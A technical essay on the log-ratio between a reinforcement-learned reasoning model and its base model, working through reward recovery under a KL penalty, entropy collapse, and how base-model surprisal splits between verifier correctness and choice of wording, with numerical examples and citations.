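# Entropy collapse and base-model surprisal: what the log-ratio of a sharpened reasoning model says about its reward

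## What is the log-ratio, and when does it reveal a reward?

Given some text, a large language model computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It writes a response by sampling a token, appending it to the text and repeating. Reasoning models, which are built for mathematics, programming and similar work, are trained in two stages. The first fits the model to existing text. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, an automatic procedure scores them, and training raises the probability of those that scored well. The base model is the model before reinforcement learning, with probabilities π0, and the trained policy is the model afterwards, with probabilities π.

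The log-ratio of a text is log π minus log π0, where π is the probability the model assigns to the text after reinforcement learning and π0 is the probability the base model assigns to it. It is positive if reinforcement learning made the text more likely and negative if it made the text less likely. Under one standard training objective, the log-ratio equals the reward that training maximised, up to a scale and a constant, so anyone with both models can work out what the training rewarded without seeing the reward. The result is exact, but it requires strict conditions that several well-known recipes for reasoning models do not meet.

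### Surprisal, entropy and the log-ratio

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Surprisal is the negative log of a probability, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A token with probability 0.9 has a surprisal of 0.11 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has 4.6 nats. Because the log of a product is a sum of logs, the surprisal of a response is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. A 2,000-token solution that averages 0.3 nats per token therefore has a surprisal of 600 nats, even if no single token is unlikely.

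Entropy is a model's average surprisal at its own outputs. A model that splits its probability evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats at that position, one that splits it 99 to 1 has 0.06, and a deterministic model has zero. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang et al., 2025) computes the entropy at each position and averages it over sampled responses. Entropy collapse is a rapid fall in that average during reinforcement learning. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports entropy collapse in its first runs, where the sampled responses for some prompts were nearly identical.

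If the base model gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the trained policy gives it 0.8, the token's log-ratio is log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, or 1.39 nats. The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Other names for this quantity include "implicit reward" and "policy shift", and *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses Δlog p for the token-level version.

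### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program called a verifier can score responses without a human or a learned judge. It returns 1 if a response is correct and 0 if not, typically by comparing the final answer with the known one. The base success rate, p, is the probability that the verifier returns 1 for the base model's response to a given prompt.

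Many reasoning models learn from the verifier through group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the current policy writes a group of responses. The algorithm scores each one, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The outcome is the response's advantage, and every token in the response receives the same one. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each incorrect one about −0.6, and the update pushes token probabilities up or down accordingly. If all 16 are correct, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches nothing. (Some recipes, *DAPO* among them, score an incorrect response −1 instead of 0. The subtraction and division remove the difference.)

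GRPO also limits how much each update can gain from changing a token's probability, usually to the gain from a 20% change in either direction. This limit uses the ratio between the current policy and the policy a moment earlier, whereas the log-ratio compares the policy with the base model. The limit therefore doesn't stop the policy from drifting far from the base model over thousands of updates.

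A separate term, the reference penalty, does restrain the drift. It subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the objective. This divergence is the average log-ratio over the trained policy's own responses, and it measures how far the policy's distribution is from the reference model's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04.

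### Solving for the reward

With the penalty in place, one can write down the best possible policy. Fix a prompt and let r(y) be the reward for response y. Training maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π0(y) ) ],

where the sum runs over all responses. Now define a distribution q by reweighting the base model:

q(y) = π0(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σ π0(y) exp( r(y)/β ).

Z is there to make the probabilities sum to one. Taking logs of the definition gives r(y) = β log( q(y)/π0(y) ) + β log Z. Putting that into J, the π0 terms cancel, and what remains is

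J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖q).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its best, zero, only when π equals q. So the optimum is π = π0 exp(r/β)/Z. Since π and q are then the same thing, the line that defined the reward in terms of q holds for the trained policy:

r(y) = β log( π(y) / π0(y) ) + β log Z.

The closed form is older than language models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) solves it for the reward and uses the result to train a policy directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model.

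With a 0/1 verifier, a prompt with p = 0.25, and β = 0.5, Z = 0.75 + 0.25 × e² ≈ 2.60, and the trained policy succeeds 71% of the time. Every correct response has a log-ratio of 1.05 and every incorrect one has −0.95. Multiplying these by β and adding β log Z gives the rewards, 1 and 0. Training multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, 2.85, whether the response is long or short and whether the base model would have produced it one time in ten or one time in a billion. The log-ratio therefore doesn't reflect a response's surprisal under the base model.

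### What the inversion leaves out, and what it takes for granted

Someone with only the two models knows neither β nor Z. Without β, they cannot recover the scale of the reward. Not knowing Z is a bigger problem because Z differs from prompt to prompt, so the log-ratio can rank responses to one prompt but cannot show that a response to one prompt earned more than a response to another. In general, no calculation can recover this information from the policy, because, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, two rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt have the same optimal policy. A 0/1 verifier is an exception if one already knows that the reward takes only those values. One correct and one incorrect response to the same prompt then determine both β and that prompt's Z, since their log-ratios differ by exactly 1/β.

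The assumptions are harder to accept. One is that training reached the optimum. At β = 0.04, a 0/1 reward would multiply the odds of a correct response by e²⁵, roughly 70 billion, so a policy at that optimum would almost never miss a problem that its base model solved one time in a million. The *DeepSeekMath* model, trained with that coefficient, got 51.7% on the MATH benchmark. That is far below what the optimum would give, though the comparison is loose because the model trained on a learned reward and the benchmark is not the training set.

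Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, wanted to rank solutions by the log-ratio but judged it unreliable, because its absolute value grows with response length and incorrect solutions tend to be longer. At the exact optimum for a 0/1 reward, the log-ratio takes only two values per prompt, regardless of length, so a policy whose log-ratio grows with length is not at that optimum.

The other assumption is that the penalty is measured against this base model. In the first reinforcement-learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), β was 0.001, and the developers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. If each stretch of 400 steps had reached its own optimum, the policy after k stretches would be π0 exp(k r/β), rescaled. The log-ratio against the original base model would then still rank responses correctly, but its scale would be k times too large. The stretches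 surely stopped short of their optima, so even the ranking isn't guaranteed.

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which inflates the reward by a factor of 2.3 when the policy succeeds 25% of the time and by about 10 when it succeeds 1% of the time. The β in the training script therefore differs from the β in the formula, and the difference varies between prompts and changes during training.

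Even a perfect inversion returns the whole reward r, with the verifier's correctness score and any other terms mixed together. For example, *DeepSeek-R1* added a bonus for keeping the reasoning in one language, and *DAPO* subtracts points from responses that run too long.

### The same result, token by token

A verifier pays out once, at the end. One might expect the log-ratios of individual tokens to mean little, then, but they have a precise reading, which Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out. Let s be the prompt plus the tokens so far, and s′ the same text with one more token. At the optimum,

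β × (log-ratio of the token) = (reward paid at this token) + V(s′) − V(s).

The value V(s) of a partial response s is β times the log of the average of exp(reward/β) over many continuations sampled from the base model. With a 0/1 verifier, that average is 1 + p(s)(e^(1/β) − 1), where p(s) is the base model's chance of reaching a correct answer from s. The reward comes only at the end, so the log-ratio of any earlier token is the change in V from adding that token, divided by β.

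With β = 0.5 again, suppose the base model's chance of success at some point is 0.25. A token that raises the chance to 0.5 has a log-ratio of +0.48, and one that cuts it to 0.05 has a log-ratio of −0.68. A token that leaves the chance at 0.25 has a log-ratio of zero, even if the base model gave that token a probability of one in a thousand. All candidates for the next token at a given point share the same V(s), so the log-ratio ranks them by V(s′). With a 0/1 reward, this is the same as ranking them by the chance of eventual success.

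With other rewards, the ranking may not match the plain average of later reward, because V is an exponential average, which gives more weight to the best continuations. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li et al., 2024) shows that V always lies between the mean and the maximum of the later rewards, close to the mean when β is large and to the maximum when β is small.

We also can't always tell from the token log-ratios whether a reward was given all at once at the end or in parts along the way, because both can lead to the same optimal policy.

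Rafailov and colleagues (2024) illustrated this with a language model trained on human preferences between summaries. They took a correct summary of an online post about a job interview, introduced two errors, a wrong salary and a wrong job level, and computed the log-ratio of each token. The errors stood out and the other tokens' log-ratios barely changed, although the training had compared only whole summaries. The demonstration is qualitative and uses preference training instead of a verifier, but it matches the theory's prediction that the log-ratio singles out the tokens responsible for the errors.

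### Recipes without a penalty

All of this depends on β being greater than zero. *DAPO* keeps GRPO's group-relative advantages but removes the reference penalty, so β is zero. The stated reason is that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway, so the penalty is unnecessary. The recipe took Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, to 50% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 30% for plain GRPO. It is unclear how much of that gain came from dropping the penalty, because the step-by-step breakdown does not include that change.

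*UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, explicitly follows *DAPO* in removing the penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to call tools while solving mathematics problems, also omits it. Hao and colleagues omit it too, citing earlier findings that training without it performs better and explores more widely.

Setting β to zero makes the formula awkward to evaluate, and it also removes π0 from the objective, leaving only the average reward. If a prompt has a thousand different correct responses, a policy that spreads its probability over all of them and a policy that writes the same one every time both score 1, although their log-ratios are very different. The base model now matters only as the starting point for training. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues described the penalty as preserving diversity and keeping a policy from collapsing onto single high-reward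 answers. Without it, how much diversity survives depends on the details of the optimisation.

One can still compute log π − log π0, and some people use it to train other models. The result can always be called a reward, but it need not be the verifier's. Rafailov and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper that any language model is the optimal policy for some token-level reward. That holds for any pair of models, including pairs not connected by reinforcement learning, and the reward is the log-ratio itself. The token-level identity of Yuan and colleagues is equally general, since they define the reward as β times the log-ratio before proving anything about it. The log-ratio could be the verifier's reward only if training penalized divergence from the base model and ran to the optimum.

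What does the log-ratio measure for a policy trained without the penalty, whose entropy may have collapsed so far that log π is close to zero along everything it writes?

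## Why does the log-ratio turn into base-model surprisal?

Surprisal is minus a log-probability, so the log-ratio is a difference between two surprisals:

log π(y) − log π0(y) = [ −log π0(y) ] − [ −log π(y) ] = (base surprisal of y) − (the policy's own surprisal at y).

This is only a rearrangement, so it holds for any two models and any text, with or without a reference penalty. If the policy gives y a probability near 1, log π(y) is close to zero and the log-ratio is approximately the base surprisal, which measures how improbable y is under the base model. The error of this approximation is exactly the policy's own surprisal. For a single token, the error is 0.01 nats when the policy's probability is 0.99, 0.11 when it is 0.9, and 0.69 when it is 0.5.

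The trained policy's surprisal is never negative, so the log-ratio can't exceed the base model's surprisal, whatever the reward was. A token that the base model gave a probability of 0.9 can't have a log-ratio above 0.11, even if the whole solution depends on it. A log-ratio of 4.6 is possible only for a token that the base model gave a probability of 0.01 or less. As training pushes π towards one, the log-ratio rises to this limit. The log-ratio of whichever token the policy writes then depends only on the probability the base model gave it.

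Whether the error is small depends on the size of the base surprisal. Suppose a 2,000-token solution has a base surprisal of 600 nats, and the policy's own surprisal averages 0.01 nats per token, or 20 nats in total. The policy would write that exact solution about twice in a billion attempts, so it is far from deterministic over whole responses. Yet the log-ratio is 580 nats, within about 3% of the base surprisal. The same 20 nats would matter a lot in a comparison between two solutions whose base surprisals differ by 10 nats.

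### Cross-entropy minus entropy

Averaging both sides over the policy's own responses gives

KL(π‖π0) = H(π, π0) − H(π).

The left side is the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio. On the right, H(π, π0) is the cross-entropy, or the average base-model surprisal of what the policy writes, and H(π) is the policy's entropy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this identity among the basics of information theory. A deterministic policy has zero entropy, so its KL divergence equals the cross-entropy.

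The average relative error of the approximation is therefore H(π)/H(π, π0), and low entropy alone doesn't make it small. For a policy with 0.05 nats of entropy per token, the approximation is good if the cross-entropy is 0.5 nats but useless if it is 0.06, because the KL divergence is then only 0.01.

The reference penalty subtracts β KL from the objective, which by the same split means subtracting β times the cross-entropy and adding β times the entropy. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), which uses a teacher model where the reference penalty has the base model, describes the entropy term as a local entropy bonus. Dropping the penalty removes both terms, so the objective no longer penalizes the policy for outputs to which the base model assigns low probability or rewards it for higher entropy.

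Ordinary reinforcement lowers entropy. *STARE* (2026), which trains with GRPO and β = 0, derives how entropy responds to a token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Raising the logit increases entropy if the token's surprisal is above the average at that position and decreases entropy if it is below. Rewarding a token that the policy already favours therefore makes the policy more certain and shrinks the error term.

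Papers that report "entropy" usually mean an average over token positions. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) distinguishes this from the entropy over whole responses, which is the expected sum of the token entropies along a sampled response. Response entropy can therefore be large even when the average per token is small. The two quantities in the ratio H(π)/H(π, π0) must both be measured per token or both per response. *Probe with Participation Trophies* also notes that low entropy means a model's output is predictable under its own distribution, which doesn't make the output right.

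KL values in training logs also need careful interpretation. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of estimating the KL divergence from samples. The K1 estimator is the log-ratio itself, summed over the tokens of a response. The K3 estimator, which popular implementations of GRPO use, is r − 1 − log r for each token, where r = π0/π. Both are correct on average, and K3 usually varies less.

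For a nearly deterministic policy, however, K3's average can depend heavily on rare samples. Suppose the base model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the policy gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The KL divergence is 1.54 nats, and K1 on the token the policy favours is 1.60, close to the base surprisal of 1.61. K3 is only 0.80 on that token but about 75 on the other, which the policy produces about once in a hundred samples. A logged average over too few samples will probably miss those cases and show about half the true divergence.

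### Four responses to one prompt

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, A, B, C and D, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The most likely one, A, is wrong, and the other three are correct. Reinforcement learning then produces a policy that writes B 97% of the time.

| Response | Verifier | π0 | π | Base surprisal | Policy's surprisal | Log-ratio |
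|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 4.61 | −3.69 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| C | 1 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 1.61 | 4.61 | −3.00 |
| D | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 4.61 | −2.30 |

The approximation works for B, where the log-ratio is 1.17 nats and the base surprisal is 1.20. The difference is the policy's surprisal of 0.03. Some of the 1.20 nats come from the verifier, which ruled out A. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the cross-entropy is 1.22, the entropy is 0.17 and the KL divergence is 1.05, so the relative error is 14%, compared with 2.5% for B alone. Most of the entropy comes from the 3% of cases in which the policy writes something other than B.

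The last column fails as a reward because C and D are correct but score almost as badly as A, the wrong response. The largest gap is between B and the other three. With a reference penalty and β = 0.5, the optimal policy would have given B, C and D the same log-ratio, 0.42, and A a log-ratio of −1.58, so we could have recovered the verifier's verdicts from the log-ratios.

A has the lowest score only because the base model gave it the highest probability. The policy gives A, C and D the same probability, so their log-ratios differ only because of π0. If A had been correct and D wrong, and training had still ended at this policy, every number in the last column would be the same. D would then have the second-highest score of the four despite being wrong.

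### Chosen and rejected tokens

The same thing happens at each token position. A nearly deterministic policy gives one candidate token almost all the probability. I'll call that token chosen and the others rejected.

A chosen token that the base model also expected has a log-ratio near zero. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. It compares a large language model with a small one instead of a trained policy with its base, but the arithmetic is the same. After the fragment "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability of about 0.99, and the log-ratio was 0.0006. The smaller model's surprisal was about 0.01, so treating the log-ratio as surprisal is wrong by a factor of more than ten, but the absolute error is only about a hundredth of a nat, which rarely matters.

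Most positions in a reasoning model's output seem to be like this. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it, at every position of the trained models' own solutions to AIME 2024 problems. The trained model's next-token distribution was almost the same as the base model's at more than 83% of positions for the *DAPO* model and more than 98% for SimpleRL, a model trained with GRPO. At most of these unchanged positions, both the base and trained models were confident. The approximation fails at the others, where both were undecided, though a fully collapsed policy has no such positions. For example, if both models split their probability evenly between two phrasings, the token that gets written has a base surprisal of 0.69 but a log-ratio of zero.

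A chosen token that had low probability under the base model has a large positive log-ratio. If its probability rises from 0.05 under the base model to 0.98 under the collapsed policy, the log-ratio is 2.98 and the base surprisal is 3.00. Tokens like this account for nearly all of a collapsed policy's log-ratio.

In models that haven't collapsed, the approximation may also be worst at these tokens. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* groups tokens by log-ratio and finds that those with the highest values have clearly lower probabilities than other tokens in both the base and trained models, even though training raised them substantially. A token whose probability rises from 0.05 to 0.40 has a log-ratio of 2.08, which is 0.92 below its base surprisal. Such gaps can occur even when average entropy across a response is low, because most of the response is routine text.

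The surprisal result doesn't cover rejected tokens, which usually have large negative log-ratios. For these tokens, the policy's own surprisal, which vanishes for a chosen token, is larger than the base surprisal. For response A in the example, the policy's surprisal is 4.61 and the base surprisal is 0.92.

The KL divergence barely reflects this, because it averages over what the policy writes. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) notes that, between a student model and its teacher, a divergence of this form ignores anything the teacher favours but the student never produces. In the four-response example, A, C and D together contribute −0.09 to a total of 1.05.

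Rejected tokens matter when the log-ratio is used to score text that the policy didn't write, such as the base model's solutions or every token in the vocabulary. The histograms in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* show that log-ratios on AIME solutions from either model are mostly near zero, with a positive tail of tokens that the trained model favours and a negative tail of tokens that the base model favours. Only the positive tail can be base surprisal, since surprisal is never negative.

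A rejected token's log-ratio can also be positive. In another example from *Contrastive Decoding*, the large model gave the nonsense token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the small model gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Neither model would ever generate it, yet its log-ratio of 10.6 was the highest of any candidate, well above that of the correct answer, "1961".

### What sets the leftover probabilities

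The log-ratio of a rejected token depends on how much probability training happened to leave it. If C in the example had ended at one in a million instead of 0.01, and the difference had gone to B, C's log-ratio would have been −12.2 instead of −3.0. The policy would write B 98% of the time instead of 97%, and few tests of its behaviour would detect the change.

Training has little direct control over that number. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) derives how an update on one sampled token a changes the logits. With advantage Â, the push is (1 − π(a))Â on the logit of a and −π(x)Â on the logit of any other token x. If x has probability one in a million, the push on its logit is only a millionth the size of the advantage.

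The probability of x still falls when the logit of a rises, because probabilities must sum to one. But all the rare candidates at that position fall by nearly the same factor, including any that would have led to a correct answer. If nothing else affected these probabilities, the log-ratios of initially rare tokens would reflect how far the favoured token had risen, and would give almost no information about which of the rare tokens were better.

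Training pushes rare tokens only weakly on average, because the policy seldom samples them. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* emphasises that low-probability tokens get the largest gradients, but this is true only when they are sampled. A token with a probability of 0.001 gets nearly the full push of one advantage, but only about once in a thousand visits to that position. Its average push is therefore about 0.001 of the advantage, against 0.25 for a token with a probability of 0.5. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) likewise concludes that under REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, likely tokens get much stronger updates, and a good low-probability option may never get enough reinforcement to survive.

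Penalties on incorrect responses don't help the rare tokens much either. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) shows that when an update penalises a sampled token, the logits of the alternatives rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely alternative gains the most. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the result the "squeezing effect". Most of the probability taken from the penalised token goes to the output that was already most likely, and unlikely outputs can lose probability too. The effect is stronger when the penalised token was already improbable. A penalty on one token can therefore leave a correct alternative with a very negative log-ratio.

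These derivations all treat the logits at one position as if training could adjust them independently of other positions. In a real network, every position shares the same weights, so updates on other prompts also move the logits of rare tokens. Some of that movement may carry information about which tokens tend to be good and some is surely drift, but the log-ratio doesn't separate the two.

Numerical error is a smaller problem, though it also mainly affects rejected tokens. Reinforcement-learning systems often run the same weights through fast software to write responses and more precise software to compute updates, and the two round differently. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* that if rounding shifts each logit by at most a small ε, the error in a token's log-probability is at most about 2ε(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. With ε = 0.1, the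 limit is 0.002 nats for a token at 0.99 and 0.2 nats for a token near zero.

Measured gaps are mostly small. *Relax* (2026) reports an average difference of 0.0122 in log-probability for Qwen3-4B in BF16, a 16-bit number format, and 0.0016 in FP16, which keeps three more bits of precision. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) also attributes the gaps to BF16's coarse rounding. But *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) finds gaps near 1.0 on individual tokens. These comparisons use tokens that the policy sampled, so gaps on rejected tokens may well be larger. An error of one nat wouldn't make a log-ratio of −12 look positive, but it could reverse the order of C and D, which are 0.7 apart.

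Weighting log-ratios by probability can keep rejected tokens from dominating. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) wanted to use the log-ratio between two language models as a reward, but the raw version gave large values to "junk" tokens that neither model would write. They therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the token's probabilities under the two models. When they tested this on a small Gemma model they had trained to favour ten words associated with authority, the weighted score recovered those words better than any other measure they tried.

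The weighting suits their purpose of finding differences that show up in what the models write, but it doesn't recover the verifier's verdicts in the four-response example. B now scores 0.75, A −0.76, C −0.31 and D −0.13. C and D still score negative, and they rank above A only because the base model gave them less probability.

*Sparse but Critical* avoids the problem by measuring change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model's distribution with the average of the two and cannot exceed 0.69 nats. The paper uses this measure partly because extreme values can dominate a KL divergence. However, the measure has no sign, so it shows how much a distribution changed but not which tokens gained probability.

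*Contrastive Decoding* is stricter and discards any token less than a tenth as likely as the large model's most likely token. This removes "NetMessage". For the trained policy in the example, the same rule gives a cutoff of 0.097, which removes A, C and D and leaves nothing to compare B with.

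## How much of that surprisal comes from the verifier?

A policy that always writes response B in the four-response example has a log-ratio of 1.20 nats, the base surprisal of B. Being correct accounts for only 0.51 of them. The base model is correct with probability p = 0.6, and when it is correct, it writes B half the time. Since 0.30 = 0.6 × 0.5, taking minus logs gives 1.20 = 0.51 + 0.69. The same split works for any correct response y:

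−log π0(y) = −log p + [ −log π0(y given correct) ].

The −log p part is the surprisal of the base model being correct, and it is the same for B, C and D. The part in brackets, which we call the choice term, measures how improbable y was among the correct responses. The verifier gives no reason to choose one of these responses over another, because it returns 1 for all three. A policy that always writes D earns the same reward as one that always writes B, but its log-ratio is 0.51 + 1.79 = 2.30, almost twice as large.

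### Weakening the penalty

With a reference penalty of β = 0.5, the optimal policy produces A 8% of the time, B 46%, C 31% and D 15%. Its log-ratios do not contain the choice term. They are 0.42 and −1.58, as in the last section, and differ by 1/β = 2.

Both numbers follow from the success rates before and after training, p and μ. Training must multiply the probability of each correct response by μ/p, so each has a log-ratio of log(μ/p). For wrong responses, the log-ratio is log((1 − μ)/(1 − p)). Here μ is 0.917.

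Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, prove an equivalent result, that at this optimum each correct response gains probability in proportion to the probability it already had. They call this a reinforcement bias that sharpens the distribution. In the example, B gains 0.159 and D gains 0.053, but B was already three times as likely as D, so the ratio between them doesn't change. The optimum moves probability from wrong responses to correct ones without sharpening the distribution among the correct ones.

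As β shrinks, μ approaches 1 and the log-ratio of a correct response approaches −log p. The table compares these optima with policies that put all their probability on one correct response.

| Response | Verifier | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β → 0 | Always B | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.58 | −9.49 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| B | 1 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.20 | −∞ |
| C | 1 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −∞ | −∞ |
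| D | 1 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −∞ | 2.30 |

As β → 0, the penalised optimum converges to the filtered base distribution, which drops the wrong responses and rescales the rest to sum to one. It gives B, C and D probabilities of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) proves this convergence, and *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) states the same limit. Rescaling divides the base probability of every correct response by p, so each has a log-ratio of exactly −log p.

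Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows why −log p is the right amount to attribute to the verifier. Of all policies that are always correct, the filtered base distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base model, and that divergence is −log p. Any divergence beyond that comes from preferring some correct responses to others.

In this limit, the log-ratio still separates right from wrong responses perfectly. It also gives the base success rate, since exp(−0.51) = 0.6. But we still can't use it to compare rewards across prompts, because a correct response to a problem that the base model solves 1% of the time has a log-ratio of 4.61, nine times the 0.51 here.

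A single β also leaves different prompts at different distances from the limit. By Dymetman's formula, for the optimal policy to succeed 90% of the time, β must be 0.23 on a prompt where the base model succeeds 10% of the time, but 0.45 on one where it succeeds half the time.

The filtered base distribution is not deterministic. In the example, its entropy is 1.01 nats, compared with 1.28 for the base model. Filtering can even raise entropy. Suppose the base model gives one wrong response a probability of 0.9 and ten correct responses 0.01 each. Filtering makes the ten correct responses equally likely, which raises the entropy from 0.56 nats to 2.30. Wu and colleagues state as a theorem that reinforcement learning with a verifier never raises the entropy of the answer distribution. This example satisfies the theorem's conditions, so the theorem as stated conflicts with their own limit. A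 correct/incorrect reward therefore doesn't require entropy to collapse.

### No penalty is different from a vanishing one

With any positive β, however small, the filtered base distribution scores higher on the objective than a policy that always writes B. At β = 0 the two score the same, because the objective is, in Dymetman's description, completely flat over all the policies that are always correct. Wu and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the filtered base distribution the "KL-free limit" and apply it to recipes such as *DAPO*, which train without a reference penalty. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) is more careful, describing the base model conditioned on being correct as one of the optimal solutions when there is no penalty.

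On that flat region, the training dynamics tend to favour a single correct response. For any policy that is always correct, the average log-ratio obeys

KL(π‖π0) = −log p + KL(π‖filtered base distribution).

The last term is zero for the filtered base distribution. For a policy that always writes y, it equals the choice term of y.

For a policy that still makes mistakes, the part that depends only on success rates changes slightly, to μ log(μ/p) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − p)). Dymetman derives this as the smallest KL divergence at which a policy can succeed with probability μ. The nearly collapsed policy from the last section, which writes B 97% of the time and succeeds 99% of the time, has a KL divergence of 1.05 nats. Of this, 0.46 comes from its success rate and 0.59 from favouring B over C and D. The verifier therefore accounts for a little under half of the average log-ratio in this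 example.

At realistic solution lengths, the verifier accounts for almost none of the surprisal. If a 2,000-token solution has a base surprisal of 600 nats and the base model solves the problem a quarter of the time, −log p is 1.39 nats and the choice term is the other 598.6. Even if the base model solved the problem one time in a million, −log p would be only 13.8 nats. Most of the choice term presumably reflects wording, notation and the order of the steps, since a problem with a single right answer has many acceptable write-ups. A policy that has collapsed onto one write-up has a log-ratio in the hundreds of nats mainly because it always phrases the solution the same way.

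The same arithmetic shows that even a small β can impose a strong penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* used β = 0.001 in its first stage. At that value, ignoring GRPO's rescaling of the reward, the penalty would subtract 0.6 from the reward of a policy that always wrote that one solution, but only 0.0014 from the reward of the filtered base distribution. Full collapse onto one long response is therefore far from the optimum even at that β. In *DeepSeek-R1*, though, the penalty applied only to drift since the latest change of reference model.

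A penalty gives much less protection on short responses. Dymetman trains a toy model on the 27 possible sequences of three tokens, with a verifier that accepts the nine whose first and last tokens match. The toy model can represent any single correct sequence but not the filtered base distribution, because its last token can't depend on its first. At β = 0.01, the toy model puts 99.6% of its probability on one sequence. Its entropy is 0.04 nats, against about 2.0 for the filtered base distribution. The base surprisal of a three-token sequence is only a few nats, so the penalty takes away at most a few hundredths of the reward.

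A stricter verifier would have produced exactly the same log-ratios as a collapsed policy. If the verifier accepted only B, the base success rate would be 0.30. As the penalty approaches zero, B's log-ratio would approach −log 0.30 = 1.20 and those of A, C and D would approach −∞, which matches the "Always B" column of the table. From this prompt alone, we can't tell whether the verifier rejected C and D, or accepted them but the policy stopped producing them during training anyway.

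Incomplete sampling can produce the same confusion even with the penalty in place. Gai and colleagues analyse training in which a correct response counts as correct only if it appeared in a batch of samples from the base model. If only B appeared, the optimum at β = 0.5 gives B a log-ratio of 0.93 and gives A, C and D −1.07 each, even though C and D are correct and A is wrong.

### Sharpening without a verifier

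A model can also become nearly deterministic with no verifier at all. One way is to raise the base model's probabilities to a power α above 1 and rescale them, which gives the power distribution. The log-ratio of a response is then

(α − 1) log π0(y) − log Σ π0(y′)^α,

where the sum runs over all responses y′. At α = 4, the log-ratios are 0.59 for A, −0.27 for B, −1.49 for C and −3.57 for D. The only positive one belongs to the wrong response. Accuracy falls from 60% to 28%, and as α grows without limit the model settles on A, whose log-ratio becomes −log 0.40 = 0.92. That is A's base surprisal, just as the log-ratio of an always-B policy is B's. It is also higher than the 0.51 that every correct response gets in the filtered base distribution. A positive log-ratio therefore doesn't certify that a response is correct.

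The formula for recovering a reward still works here. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) shows that the power distribution is the optimum of penalised reinforcement learning when the reward is the base model's own log-probability and β = 1/(α − 1). At α = 4, β is 1/3. Multiplying the gap between the log-ratios of A and B by 1/3 gives 0.29, which is log(0.40/0.30), the difference in their rewards. The log-ratio correctly recovers what the objective rewarded, which was the response's likelihood under the base model.

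Whether such sharpening helps depends on which responses the base model prefers. Tomihari and Sato prove that accuracy rises with α when correctness and log π0 have a positive covariance under the current distribution, and falls when the covariance is negative. In *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) write the rate at which accuracy changes with α as P(1 − P)δ, where P is the current accuracy and δ is the average log π0 of correct responses minus that of wrong ones. In the example, δ is initially −1.52 − (−0.92) = −0.61, so accuracy begins to fall immediately.

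For very large α, only the most likely correct response and the most likely wrong one matter. The wrong response, A, has a higher base probability than the correct one, B, so the model always fails a problem it used to solve 60% of the time. Xiao and colleagues point out that δ can change sign as α increases, in which case moderate sharpening helps and strong sharpening hurts, or the reverse.

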